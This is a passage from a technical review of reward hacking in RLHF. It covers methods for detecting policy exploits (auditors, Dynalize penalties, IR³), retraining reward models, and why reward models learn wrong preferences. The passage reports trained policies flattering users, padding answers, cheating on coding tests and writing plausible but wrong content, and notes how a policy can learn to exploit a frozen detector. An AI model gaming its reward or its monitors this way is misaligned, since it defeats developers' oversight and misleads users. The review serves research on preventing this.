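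Ensemble disagreement estimates roughly the same quantity. In this simplified model, the spread in scores among reward models trained on different samples of comparisons would be approximately proportional to that distance. This link is an inference from the formula, but it suggests that both signals are limited in the same way, because they detect unfamiliar responses, which may be good or bad.

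An exploit that the SFT model already uses would not look unusual in InfoRM's representation. For example, invented details were common before any reinforcement learning in the experiments of Wang, Du and colleagues, so they would probably sit among the ordinary SFT responses. InfoRM's experiments don't test this weakness, because the three kinds of exploit that GPT-4 looked for don't include invented facts or flattery.

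### A classifier trained on exploits

Adversarial Reward Auditing trains a detector, called the auditor, to recognize exploits from examples. The auditor is a small neural network that takes the reward model's final internal activations as input and estimates the probability that a response is genuine.

The auditor needs examples of both genuine responses and exploits. Beigi and colleagues take the genuine examples from the preferred responses in the original human comparisons. They also check these against the true metrics for each task, so the method is not entirely label-free. For exploits, they use the attacking policy's outputs, and the filter mentioned earlier uses two scores to select those most likely to be exploits.

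The excess-reward score G compares the attacker's response y_h with the human-labeled pair for the same prompt:

$$G=\max\left(0,\ \frac{R(x,y_h)-R(x,y_w)}{|R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)|}\right)$$

The direction score C asks whether the attacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same way as the preferred response does. With e as the reward model's activations for a response, it is the cosine of the angle between two differences:

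$$C=\cos\big(e_h-e_l,\ e_w-e_l\big)$$

The auditor learns to reject responses with a high combined score, (1 − C)G. Suppose the rejected response has a reward of 1, the preferred response 2 and the attacker's response 4, so G is 2. The combined score is then 0.2 if the attacker's response lies in nearly the same direction as the preferred one (C = 0.9), and 2 if the directions are unrelated (C = 0).

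This rule relies on a real improvement resembling the improvement people chose for that prompt, so it could flag an excellent answer of a very different kind as an exploit. If people chose the preferred response because it was longer, an absurdly long answer may have a high C and go unflagged. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss failures that follow the preference direction or come from the preference data.

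### How well the auditor detects exploits

The auditor's average detection rate of 82%, given earlier, is an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.82 for flattery, 0.79 for excessive length and 0.84 for cheating on coding tasks.

The direction score helps choose the training examples, so the auditor might have learned only to recognize that direction. To check this, Beigi and colleagues built a second test in which the exploits pointed in the preferred direction and the genuine responses did not.

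| Detector | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor trained with both scores | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Auditor trained with excess reward only | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Auditor trained with direction only | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Direction itself, without an auditor | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Excess reward contributes the most to flagging unlabeled exploits. The full auditor lost little accuracy when the directions were misleading, so it must have learned something about the exploits other than the directions.

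Each auditor above was trained and tested on the same kind of exploit. Testing an auditor on a task it hasn't seen better indicates how well it would detect unforeseen exploits. When auditors were trained on flattery and tested on length, or the reverse, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test task was coding, it fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, close to guessing.

The paper also reports misclassification rates of 4% to 9%, which look much better than its AUCs but can't come from the same test set. For flattery, error rates of 6.8% and 8.6% imply an AUC of at least 0.85, but the reported AUC is 0.82. The test that produced the misclassification rates may be easier because all its responses had rewards above 0.85 and its genuine examples came from the same pool as the auditor's training data.

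When an exploit is new and still rare, even a detector with low error rates would produce many false alarms. Suppose a detector misclassifies 5% of genuine responses and 5% of exploits. If 1% of the policy's responses are exploits, only 16% of the flagged responses will be real exploits. If the exploit spreads to 40% of responses, 93% of the flagged responses will be real exploits. A developer who wants to catch an exploit early would need to look for patterns across many flagged responses.

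### Reducing the reward for suspected exploits

After training the auditor, Beigi and colleagues freeze it and use it to train a new policy with the gated reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y)=R(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

A is the auditor's probability that the response is genuine. The exponent γ is 2 for flattery and length and 3 for coding. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%.

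These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Flattery here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Measure | SFT model | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 157 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 18.4% |

The improvement came with little loss of quality. The helpfulness score was 78.6, compared with 79.2 for PPO, and the share of coding problems solved on the first attempt rose from 37.1% to 38.4%.

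The gain partly carried over to exploits the auditor hadn't been trained on. An auditor trained on flattery reduced average length from 347 to 178 tokens, but cheating on coding tasks fell only from 61.3% to 48.2%. The gated runs also include a KL penalty, and in the main experiments with Llama 2 7B, PPO with a KL penalty and no auditor had a cheating rate of 47.9%. The auditor may therefore have contributed nothing on coding.

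Multiplying the reward can also backfire when the reward is negative. If R is −2 and A is 0.2, the gated reward is −0.08, so the suspected exploit scores higher than before. A developer therefore has to add a constant to make the scores positive first, and the size of that constant affects how much the gate lowers them.

The policy could also learn to exploit a frozen auditor. Beigi and colleagues argue that the auditor will withstand ordinary training because it has already faced an attacker that tried to evade it. Their results support this for the length of their runs, but Chi and colleagues' student model learned to exploit a frozen discriminator.

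### Reconstructing what the policy learned to value

A second method by some of the same researchers works after training has finished. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) samples one response from the trained policy and four from the model it started as, then trains a new reward network to pick out the trained policy's response. As with the GAN discriminators described earlier, the network's ideal score is the logarithm of the response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a constant for each prompt. The score therefore shows which responses reinforcement learning made more common, whether good or bad.

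A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of active features, divides the reward score into each feature's contribution. The method treats features as exploits if they contribute unusually much to the score on known exploits. The total contribution of those features detected exploits with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 in three settings, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward score alone.

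These AUCs are higher than the auditor's, but the method first needs roughly 100 to 500 labeled exploits, so it helps find more cases of a known problem. Its first stage needs no such labels. A developer could use that stage to list everything that training changed, though someone would still have to judge which changes are bad.

### A language model that reads the outputs

Some exploits are visible only across many responses. One counseling reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, but a counselor who starts most replies that way sounds mechanical. Dynalize, a method from Baldo and colleagues, uses a large language model to find such patterns while the policy trains.

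1. Every five training steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts, with their reward scores. Labels show which responses scored above the average for their prompt.
2. It looks for flaws that the high-scoring responses share and describes them as penalties. The method adds at most one new penalty at a time, and only if the flaw appears under at least two prompts.
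3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every training response against all active penalties.
4. The method drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses trigger it any more.

With v_j = 1 if a response triggers penalty j and 0 otherwise, the training reward becomes

$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\sum_{j\in\mathcal B_t}v_j(x,y)$$

where 𝓑_t is the set of active penalties. In Bradley-Terry terms, a penalty of 0.5 points cancels a preference of 62% to 38%. Writing and checking penalties doesn't change the reward model, so Dynalize repairs the training reward rather than the reward model itself.

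Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 200 steps on two tasks. For counseling, the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and a benchmark scored whole conversations from 1 to 6. For creative writing, the reward model was trained on human preferences between stories, and a benchmark scored the policy's stories from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Counseling, reward model only | Counseling, Dynalize | Writing, reward model only | Writing, Dynalize |
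|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Benchmark, end of training | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Reward model's score, end of training | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. Dynalize scored lower on the reward model but higher on both benchmarks. In writing, its lead when comparing best checkpoints was about two thirds of its lead at the end of training, so the benefit there came mostly from better writing rather than from delaying the decline.

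Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Such patterns also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum where the writing prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

With Dynalize, "Okay" spread in the same way at first and declined only after a matching penalty took effect. Sampling causes some of this delay. If 1% of replies contain a pattern, each check has about a 4% chance of finding it under two of the 16 sampled prompts, assuming the replies are independent. If 10% of replies contain it, the chance is 84%. The method therefore can't prevent an exploit from appearing, but it can usually react before the pattern dominates.

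Baldo and colleagues tested whether a reward model would detect such repetition if given a longer conversation. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model's input included the earlier replies. When the policy trained on the reward model alone, the benchmark score still rose and then fell. The penalties from this run again included stacked questions and menus of options.

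### Whose judgement replaces the human's?

Disagreement and distance from the SFT responses add no new judgement about quality, so they can't separate unexpectedly good responses from unexpectedly bad ones. In Adversarial Reward Auditing, the old human choices define the preferred direction, and task metrics confirm the genuine examples. Dynalize uses GLM 5.2 to define what counts as a flaw and the smaller Qwen model to detect it.

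What GLM 5.2 finds also depends partly on the developers' prompt, which lists typical exploits such as inflated length, stacked questions and formulaic openings. Twelve of the 20 counseling penalties explicitly mention added length, so the results are only partial evidence that the method can discover exploits nobody expected. The writing penalties are more varied. One is for villains who abandon their beliefs after a short speech, and another is for guilty characters who turn out to have secretly saved lives.

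GLM 5.2's judgments can also override the human preferences used to train the reward model. Several counseling penalties target replies that restate what the patient said or explain why an exercise works. Both are common counseling techniques, and the psychologists may have preferred them for good reason. The penalties apply only when GLM 5.2 classifies the restating or explaining as excessive, but no psychologist checked those classifications.

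The benchmark can't show whether the penalties removed exploits or replaced the psychologists' preferences with the language model's, because the three models that graded the counseling conversations were also language models. About half of the improvement at the end of training came from one of the five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural rather than formulaic. The policy gained 1.14 points on that criterion but only 0.19 on clinical accuracy and competence. A blind comparison by psychologists would settle the question.

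## Which exploits survive after the reward model has been updated?

Developers can use examples of a policy's exploits to train a better reward model. To test whether this works, researchers have to optimize a new policy against the retrained reward model and look for exploits again. Many papers don't include this test. *RewardExplainer*, for example, found six biases in a Mistral-based reward model, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on such biases improved three reward models' scores on two bias benchmarks, but those scores can't show what a policy would exploit next.

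### Retraining on the counseling exploits

Baldo and colleagues ran the full test on their counseling task. Dynalize, their method for writing penalties during training, had produced 20 penalties, and the policy's saved responses contained many examples of each penalized flaw. For each prompt, the researchers chose a preferred response that triggered no penalty and scored above the 75th percentile on the original reward model. They paired it with a response that triggered at least one penalty.

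This gave about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the roughly 30,000 in the original training set. The new reward model's test accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. When a policy trained against the new model, its reward kept rising while its score on the counseling benchmark rose and then fell, just as before. Adding Dynalize's penalties to the new reward model again gave better results than using it alone.

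The way Baldo and colleagues chose the pairs may have weakened the repair. They did not require the original reward model to have ranked a pair wrongly, and training a reward model on pairs it already ranks correctly changes it little. A response from the top quarter of scores beats a random response about 88% of the time, so if penalized responses had scored no higher than others, the original model would already have ranked about 88% of the new pairs correctly. Penalized responses probably did score higher, which would lower that figure, but the paper doesn't report the actual share.

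Retraining would also reinforce any flaw that the original reward model overrated and no penalty covered, because the preferred responses were chosen by their original score and would often contain that flaw. Both concerns are inferences from the design. Repeating the experiment with only the wrongly ranked pairs would test the first one.

### Comparing the old and new exploits

Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits found with the new reward model as mostly different from the old ones, but their appendix only partly supports this. The table below matches the 15 new penalties with the original 20 by description, which requires some judgement.

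| Found with the retrained reward model | Closest original penalty |
|---|---|
| Stacked questions; one question expanded into a chain | Stacked questions |
| Two penalties for restating the patient's words before a question | Restatement before a question |
| Over-explained clinical rationale | Over-elaborated clinical rationale |
| Multiple-choice options inside a question | Either/or menus |
| Interpretation beyond the patient's words | Insights attributed to the patient |
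| Long hypothetical scenarios; interpretive prefaces; overly directive plans | Partial matches only |
| Very short replies; empty closing phrases; praise for the patient's insight; asking about an exercise the patient hasn't tried yet; abstract questions | None |

Seven of the new penalties clearly repeat old ones, three overlap with old ones, and five have no counterpart. One penalty, "Stacked multi-part questions", has the same title in both lists.

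The differences also don't show that retraining closed the old exploits. Baldo and colleagues published a third list, of 13 penalties, from the run in which the policy wrote several replies per conversation. That run used the original reward model, but matching its list in the same way gives six clear repeats, three partial matches and four new penalties. The list changed about as much even though the reward model stayed the same, so much of the variation may come from the training format or from which responses the language model happened to read.

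The lists don't show how common each exploit was, either. At the end of training against the original reward model, over 90% of the policy's replies triggered at least one of the 20 penalties, and the average reply triggered more than four. Baldo and colleagues don't report these figures for the policy trained against the new reward model, so stacked questions could have become much rarer without disappearing. The new list also comes from a run with penalties switched on, while the decline in quality occurred in a run without them.

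### How much flattery and cheating remains

Beigi and colleagues did measure how often known exploits survived. They retrained a reward model on responses from their attacking policy, using ordinary preference training, and then trained a new policy against it. They also tested Adv-RM, which finds training examples through disagreement between two reward models. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

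| Behavior | SFT model | PPO, original reward model | PPO, Adv-RM | PPO, retrained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% |
| Response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% |

The SFT model already flattered users in 34.1% of cases, so it is more useful to measure how much of the increase caused by PPO remained. PPO raised the rate to 67.6%, and after retraining on attacks it was 43.1%, so (43.1 − 34.1)/(67.6 − 34.1), or 27%, of the increase remained.

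| Share of the increase that remained | Adv-RM | Retrained on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 40% | 27% |
| Response length | 28% | 21% |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 61% | 54% |

Retraining on attacks had similar results with Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It left in place 25% to 30% of the increase in flattery and 54% to 56% of the increase in cheating.

Some of the reduction may come from the KL penalty in the paper's standard training objective rather than from retraining. When PPO used a KL penalty with the original reward model, 59% of the increase in flattery and 75% of the increase in cheating remained. If the retrained runs used the same penalty, retraining lowered flattery only from 53.8% to 43.1% and cheating from 43.7% to 32.3%.

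Retraining also reduced helpfulness on the flattery task to 70.4, compared with 79.2 for PPO with the original reward model and 70.1 with the KL penalty. The auditor, a classifier that lowers the reward of suspected exploits, reduced exploits more than retraining did, with little loss of helpfulness. It left 7% of the increase in flattery and 27% of the increase in cheating.

Beigi and colleagues argue that the auditor does better because it works throughout training, whereas a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around. But they freeze the auditor before the policy starts training, so it is also a one-time fix. A more likely reason, though untested, is that the auditor learned from an attacker that kept adapting to it. The auditor's task is also simpler, since it only has to recognize exploits, not rank ordinary answers.

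### Surface patterns

Some surviving exploits are surface patterns such as length, restatement and stacked questions, which are easy to describe and label. In Beigi and colleagues' tests, retraining removed more of the increase in length than of the other two behaviors, but a fifth of the increase in length remained.

An exploit can survive because the new pairs are too few to outweigh the old labels. If the restating reply wins 60% of 6,000 old pairs, adding 750 new pairs that penalize restatement lowers its win rate only to 53%, while adding 6,000 lowers it to 30%. Rare exploits would therefore be more likely than common ones to survive retraining on a mixture like the one Baldo and colleagues used. They don't say how many pairs covered each penalty, so this is a prediction.

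Surface patterns also persist from one generation of reward models to the next. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. They also found new biases towards the styles of particular language models. They divide the biases into those that a linear change to the reward model's internal representation can correct and those that resist it. Simple biases that come from spurious correlations belong to the first group, and correcting them took little labeled data.

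### New exploits after a repair

Retraining can also create exploits. With the new counseling reward model, Dynalize penalized replies that consisted only of "Night." or "Talk soon." Most of the original penalties mentioned added length and none concerned short replies, so the rejected responses in the new pairs were probably longer than the preferred ones. The reward model may have learned to favor short replies. If so, the training data also needed pairs in which a reply is rejected for being too short.

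Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, show how often a new exploit follows a repair. They study rubrics, which are lists of scoring criteria that a language model writes for each task, rather than trained reward models. Before a policy trains on a task, their method attacks the rubric:

1. A model writes an answer that satisfies as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
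2. The attack succeeds unless the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher, on a scale where 1 means full marks.
3. After a successful attack, the model proposes new criteria. The method keeps only those that favor the honest answer over the exploit.
4. A new attack tests the revised rubric, for up to two rounds of repair.

During training, the attacker found a new exploit after the first repair in 247 of 293 cases (84%). But in the repairs that the method adopted, the exploits' average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01. That drop is probably somewhat optimistic, because the method adopted a repair only if the next attack had a smaller lead, and an attack can do worse by chance.

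Adding the attacks and repairs raised a 9-billion-parameter policy's score on a benchmark of physician-written tasks from 0.506 to 0.533, even though the repairs were incomplete. However, rubrics are easier to repair than reward models because a new criterion affects one task, while retraining a reward model can change its scores on every task.

### Exploits that look like good answers

Many of the policies' exploits in Dai and colleagues' experiments were answers with plausible but wrong content. The researchers collected 12,147 cases in which a judge who didn't see the rubric preferred a lower-scoring answer to the one with the highest rubric score. In about a third of these cases, the top-scoring answer had wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalized. One business report treated the entire market as the company's own revenue and scored 0.68, while the better answer scored 0.32.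 In another 29% of cases, the top-scoring answer exploited loosely worded criteria, such as one that gives credit for mentioning a topic "in some way".

Flattery and cheating on coding tasks can both produce responses that are fluent, relevant and well organized. In Beigi and colleagues' tests on high-scoring responses, the original reward model gave genuine responses an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34. The text therefore contained evidence of the exploits that the reward score didn't reflect.

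Cheating may have survived more often than flattery because so few honest solutions scored as highly. In one sample of coding responses with rewards above 0.85, 303 were exploits and two were genuine, compared with 74 exploits and 32 genuine responses for flattery. Adv-RM also misses any exploit that both of its reward models overrate.

### Would more rounds be enough?

A developer could keep attacking and retraining the reward model until the attacks fail. Bukharin and colleagues did this with Adv-RM, and the attacks stopped working after two rounds. Results with fresh labels also support repeated retraining. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, a gold model labeled the current policy's responses in each of four rounds. In the first round, the policy's gold reward turned negative once its KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth, policies that restarted from the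 SFT model kept a positive gold reward even at high divergence.

In that study, training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, although part of the benefit probably came from having more data. Restarting the policy from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. When researchers kept training the latest policy instead, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A developer who repairs the reward model but keeps the old policy may therefore see little benefit. Some overoptimization remained even with fresh labels, and label-free methods have less information to work with.

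When one search stops finding exploits, other methods may still find them. After Adv-RM's search stopped succeeding, policies could train for longer, but not indefinitely. In Beigi and colleagues' results, much of the flattery and cheating remained after Adv-RM. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack finds text that Adv-RM's search is unlikely to produce, but they have not tried it on an adversarially retrained reward model.

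A small test can also miss a rare exploit. Bukharin and colleagues tested attacks on 128 prompts. An attack that fails on all 128 could still have a true success rate as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Reinforcement learning samples far more than 128 responses. An exploit that appears in one of every 1,000 responses would turn up about 100 times in 100,000 samples, which gives training many chances to reinforce it.

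Adding more examples from the same search doesn't solve the problem either, because adding too many of Adv-RM's pairs made the policy worse. A better way to decide when to stop adding them would be to train an ordinary policy well past its usual stopping point, then look for exploits with a different method from the one that produced the training pairs.

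## What if the reward model learned the wrong preference?

Some exploits survive retraining because the reward model learned to prefer them in the first place. This can happen in three ways:

- The labels fit more than one preference. If every good answer in the training data is also long, the labels can't show whether people liked the quality or the length.
- The labelers preferred the worse answer, for example because it agreed with them.
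- The reward model can't express the right preference, because it is too small or lacks the necessary information.

### One set of labels, two preferences

Suppose every answer is either good or bad and either long or short. A simple reward model gives a points for quality and b points for length:

$$r = a\,[\text{good}] + b\,[\text{long}]$$

Suppose a reward model scores an answer as a[good] + b[long], where each bracket is 1 if the answer has the property and 0 otherwise. All 1,000 labeled pairs compare a good long answer with a bad short one, and people always chose the good long one. The score difference is a + b in every pair, so the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on that sum. Giving three points for quality and none for length fits the labels exactly as well as giving none for quality and three for length.

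The training procedure then determines how the points are divided. Neural networks tend to end up with small parameters, and adding a penalty of 50(a² + b²) to the total loss can represent this. The best fit is then 1.06 points for each property. But length is probably easier for a network to detect than quality, which a smaller penalty on length can represent. If that penalty is a quarter as large, the best fit to the same labels is 0.56 points for quality and 2.25 for length.

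The policy now starts writing long, bad answers. The balanced reward model scores them the same as good, short answers, and the length-leaning reward model gives them an 84% probability of being better.

Unlabeled answers can't show which preference is right. Let Q be the hypothesis that people care only about quality, L the hypothesis that they care only about length, D the labeled data and U the policy's unlabeled answers. By Bayes' rule,

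$$\frac{P(Q\mid D,U)}{P(L\mid D,U)}=\frac{P(Q)}{P(L)}\cdot\frac{P(D\mid Q)}{P(D\mid L)}\cdot\frac{P(U\mid D,Q)}{P(U\mid D,L)}$$

The second ratio on the right is 1 because both hypotheses predict the labels equally well. The third is 1 because the policy's parameters determine what it writes, regardless of what people would think of it. Unlabeled answers therefore don't change the odds, however many there are.

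Ambiguity about whether people prefer quality or length does no harm while the policy's long answers are all good and its short ones are all bad. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that ambiguity matters only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different outcomes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, in tasks with many steps, even perfectly consistent labels can leave a harmful ambiguity. For example, comparing segments of equal length can't reveal whether every step earns an extra point, but that point could determine whether an agent finishes a task or prolongs it.

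### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version of this result. Their learner receives labeled examples from a source distribution and unlabeled examples from a target distribution, and must sort the target examples into two classes. They consider three assumptions:

- **Covariate shift:** the same rule determines the labels in both distributions.
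- **Similar inputs:** the two distributions give similar probability to every region where two of the available classifiers disagree.
- **A good joint classifier:** at least one available classifier has a low error on both distributions.

Covariate shift combined with only one of the other two assumptions, similar inputs or a good joint classifier, is not enough. In either case, there are distributions for which any learner, given any number of examples, can fail. Some labeling rule will satisfy both assumptions and still, with probability at least one half, leave the learner with an error of at least 50%. Similar inputs and a good joint classifier are enough together, even for ordinary training on the source labels.

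The proof uses two labeling rules that agree on every source example and disagree on every target example. The learner gets the same data under both rules, so its target error rates under the two rules add up to 100%.

The length example fits this proof. People's preferences stay the same, and a reward model with the right values of a and b would rank every pair correctly. But the old data contain no pairs of a good short answer and a bad long one, so the inputs are not similar.

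These worst-case results show that the learner fails on some labeling rule, but the real rule may be easier. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) makes this objection to a related hardness result. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings where unlabeled target data provably help. In the length example, though, unlabeled answers would help only with a further assumption that connects them to what people want.

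A developer can also act cautiously without resolving the ambiguity. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) recommends optimizing for the worst case among all rewards that fit the feedback. If one candidate reward gives 3 points for quality and another gives 3 points for length, the policy should write answers that are both good and long. This avoids long bad answers but makes some answers longer than necessary. However, listing all the rewards that fit the labels would be very difficult for a neural network.

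### Adding 20 informative pairs

Suppose the old data also contain 20 pairs that compare a good short answer with a bad long one, and people chose the good short answer every time. A preference for quality now fits all 1,020 pairs, while a preference for length fits 1,000. But the 20 pairs are only 2% of the data, so in the balanced reward model they raise the predicted chance that people prefer the good short answer from 50% to just 55%.

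Reweighting can make much better use of these pairs. If the policy's new habits give each of them a weight of 50, the prediction rises to 89%. Without these pairs, reweighting would not help, because all the remaining pairs contain the same contrast. The nearly constant weights that Ackermann and colleagues used for language models would also have almost no effect.

Self-labeling depends on what the reward model already prefers. The length-leaning model, fitted to the 1,000 original pairs, labels long bad answers as better with 84% confidence. An 80% threshold would keep these labels, and a few hundred of them would outweigh the 20 human ones. The balanced model is only 55% confident even with the 20 human-labeled pairs, so the filter would discard the comparisons the model needs to learn from. Reweighting raises its confidence to 89%, which would be high enough for self-labeling to add correct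 labels.

Distribution matching discourages a reward model from using features that are more or less common in the policy's answers than in the labeled answers. Half of the labeled answers are long and half are good, with or without the 20 pairs. Nearly all of the policy's answers are long and few are good, so matching would discourage the use of both length and quality.

A developer can separate the two preferences by editing answers, even without the 20 pairs. They could make a good long answer worse without shortening it and label the original as better, or shorten an answer without losing quality and label the two versions as tied. But these labels rely on the developer's assumption that quality matters and length doesn't. If people preferred length, the reward model would learn the wrong preference from the edits, and the developer couldn't detect the mistake from the 1,000 original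 labels.

Adversarial search could find answers on which the two reward models disagree, but it wouldn't show which answers are good. If the target reward model favours length and the second favours quality, Adv-RM would find long, bad answers and correctly reject them. If the roles were reversed, it would find short, good answers and wrongly reject them. If both models favour length, it would miss that bias. The 20 human labels could show which reward model to trust.

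### When the labelers choose the long bad answer

Now suppose people chose the long bad answer in 12 of the 20 pairs, or 60%. The table shows the balanced reward model's fit in each case.

| Labels on the 20 pairs | Weight of each | Points for quality | Points for length | Predicted chance that the good short answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such pairs | – | 1.06 | 1.06 | 50% |
| All correct | 1 | 1.15 | 0.97 | 55% |
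| All correct | 50 | 2.13 | 0.00 | 89% |
| 60% wrong | 1 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 49% |
| 60% wrong | 50 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 42% |

With the wrong labels, the reward for length exceeds the reward for quality by 0.04 points before reweighting and by 0.34 after. A larger weight would move the prediction closer to 40%, the rate at which the labelers chose the good short answer. Reweighting makes the reward model match the most relevant labels more closely, including their errors.

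Ben-David and colleagues show a similar reversal using points between 0 and 1. In one version, the training labels are negative between 0.7 and 0.9 and positive elsewhere. The classifier can only choose a cutoff and call everything below it positive. The target points all lie above 0.9. Ordinary training puts the cutoff at 0.7 and gets every target point wrong, while reweighting moves it to 1 and gets them all right.

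In a second problem, the training data are identical but the true labels of the target points are negative. Both methods choose the same cutoffs as before, so reweighting now gets every target point wrong and ordinary training gets them all right. Covariate shift no longer holds here, as it fails to when labelers' choices differ from what the developer wants to measure.

### When the reward model can't express quality

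Suppose the reward model can measure length but not quality. The original 1,000 labels favor longer answers and the 20 additional labels favor shorter ones, so the two sets conflict even if all 20 additional labels are correct. If each additional label has a weight of 50, the two sets cancel out. With a weight of 100, the reward model learns to prefer short answers, so it ranks the 20 additional pairs correctly and the 1,000 original pairs wrongly. Changing the weights changes which pairs the model ranks wrongly, but no set of labels will let it rank both kinds correctly.

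Wang, Tian and colleagues describe a more realistic case in their survey of reward hacking. A reward model compresses many qualities into one score, so it might give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. The remedy is a more capable reward model or more information in its input, such as the results of running the code it is judging.

### High accuracy, failed policies

A reward model that always prefers the longer answer agrees with 1,000 of the 1,020 correct labels, or 98%. It would also score 98% on a test set with the same mixture of pairs. But a policy could earn the maximum reward by writing only long, bad answers.

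A low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy, even with a KL penalty. Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of bad response by 10 points and scores everything else correctly. If that kind makes up 0.1% of the data, the average error is only 0.01 points. If all other responses have equal rewards and the bad ones score 10 points higher, the optimal policy under this reward model with a penalty strength of β = 1 multiplies the odds of a bad response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so bad responses make up 96% of its output. This assumes that training reaches the optimum, which it may not in practice.

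In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) observed such failures in three simulated robot tasks. They trained small reward networks on 52,326 comparisons labeled using the true reward, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
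|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failed policies above the successful ones, so poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failures. In the feeding task's training data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor a smaller signed distance rather than a smaller absolute distance, so it rewarded moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The two measures agreed on most of the labeled behavior, so the labels were ambiguous in the same way as in the length example.

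Missing information had an even larger effect. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the feeding policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view still succeeded 99.0% of the time. In the scratching task, larger networks and more data didn't help, but adding an input that indicated a successful scratch greatly improved performance.

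Tien and colleagues chose tasks where this problem occurs, so their results don't show how common it is. Their networks also started from random parameters, whereas a language reward model starts from parameters already trained on a large amount of text.

### Do human labels favor flattery?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people favored flattery in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the human choice. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. People also favored truthful responses, and no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

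"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the false answer, because the bare correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the error, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false answer 45% of the time. Human labelers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, so some of their errors may have come from not knowing the facts rather than from a preference for flattery.

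But agreeing with the user isn't always a fault, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the chosen response was the one that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

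| User's claim | Helpful and Harmless | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model could still learn from such labels that agreement is good in general. Flattery can therefore come from ambiguous labels even when the labelers choose well. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims looks more like the result of labeling errors, and reweighting towards such conversations would increase their effect.

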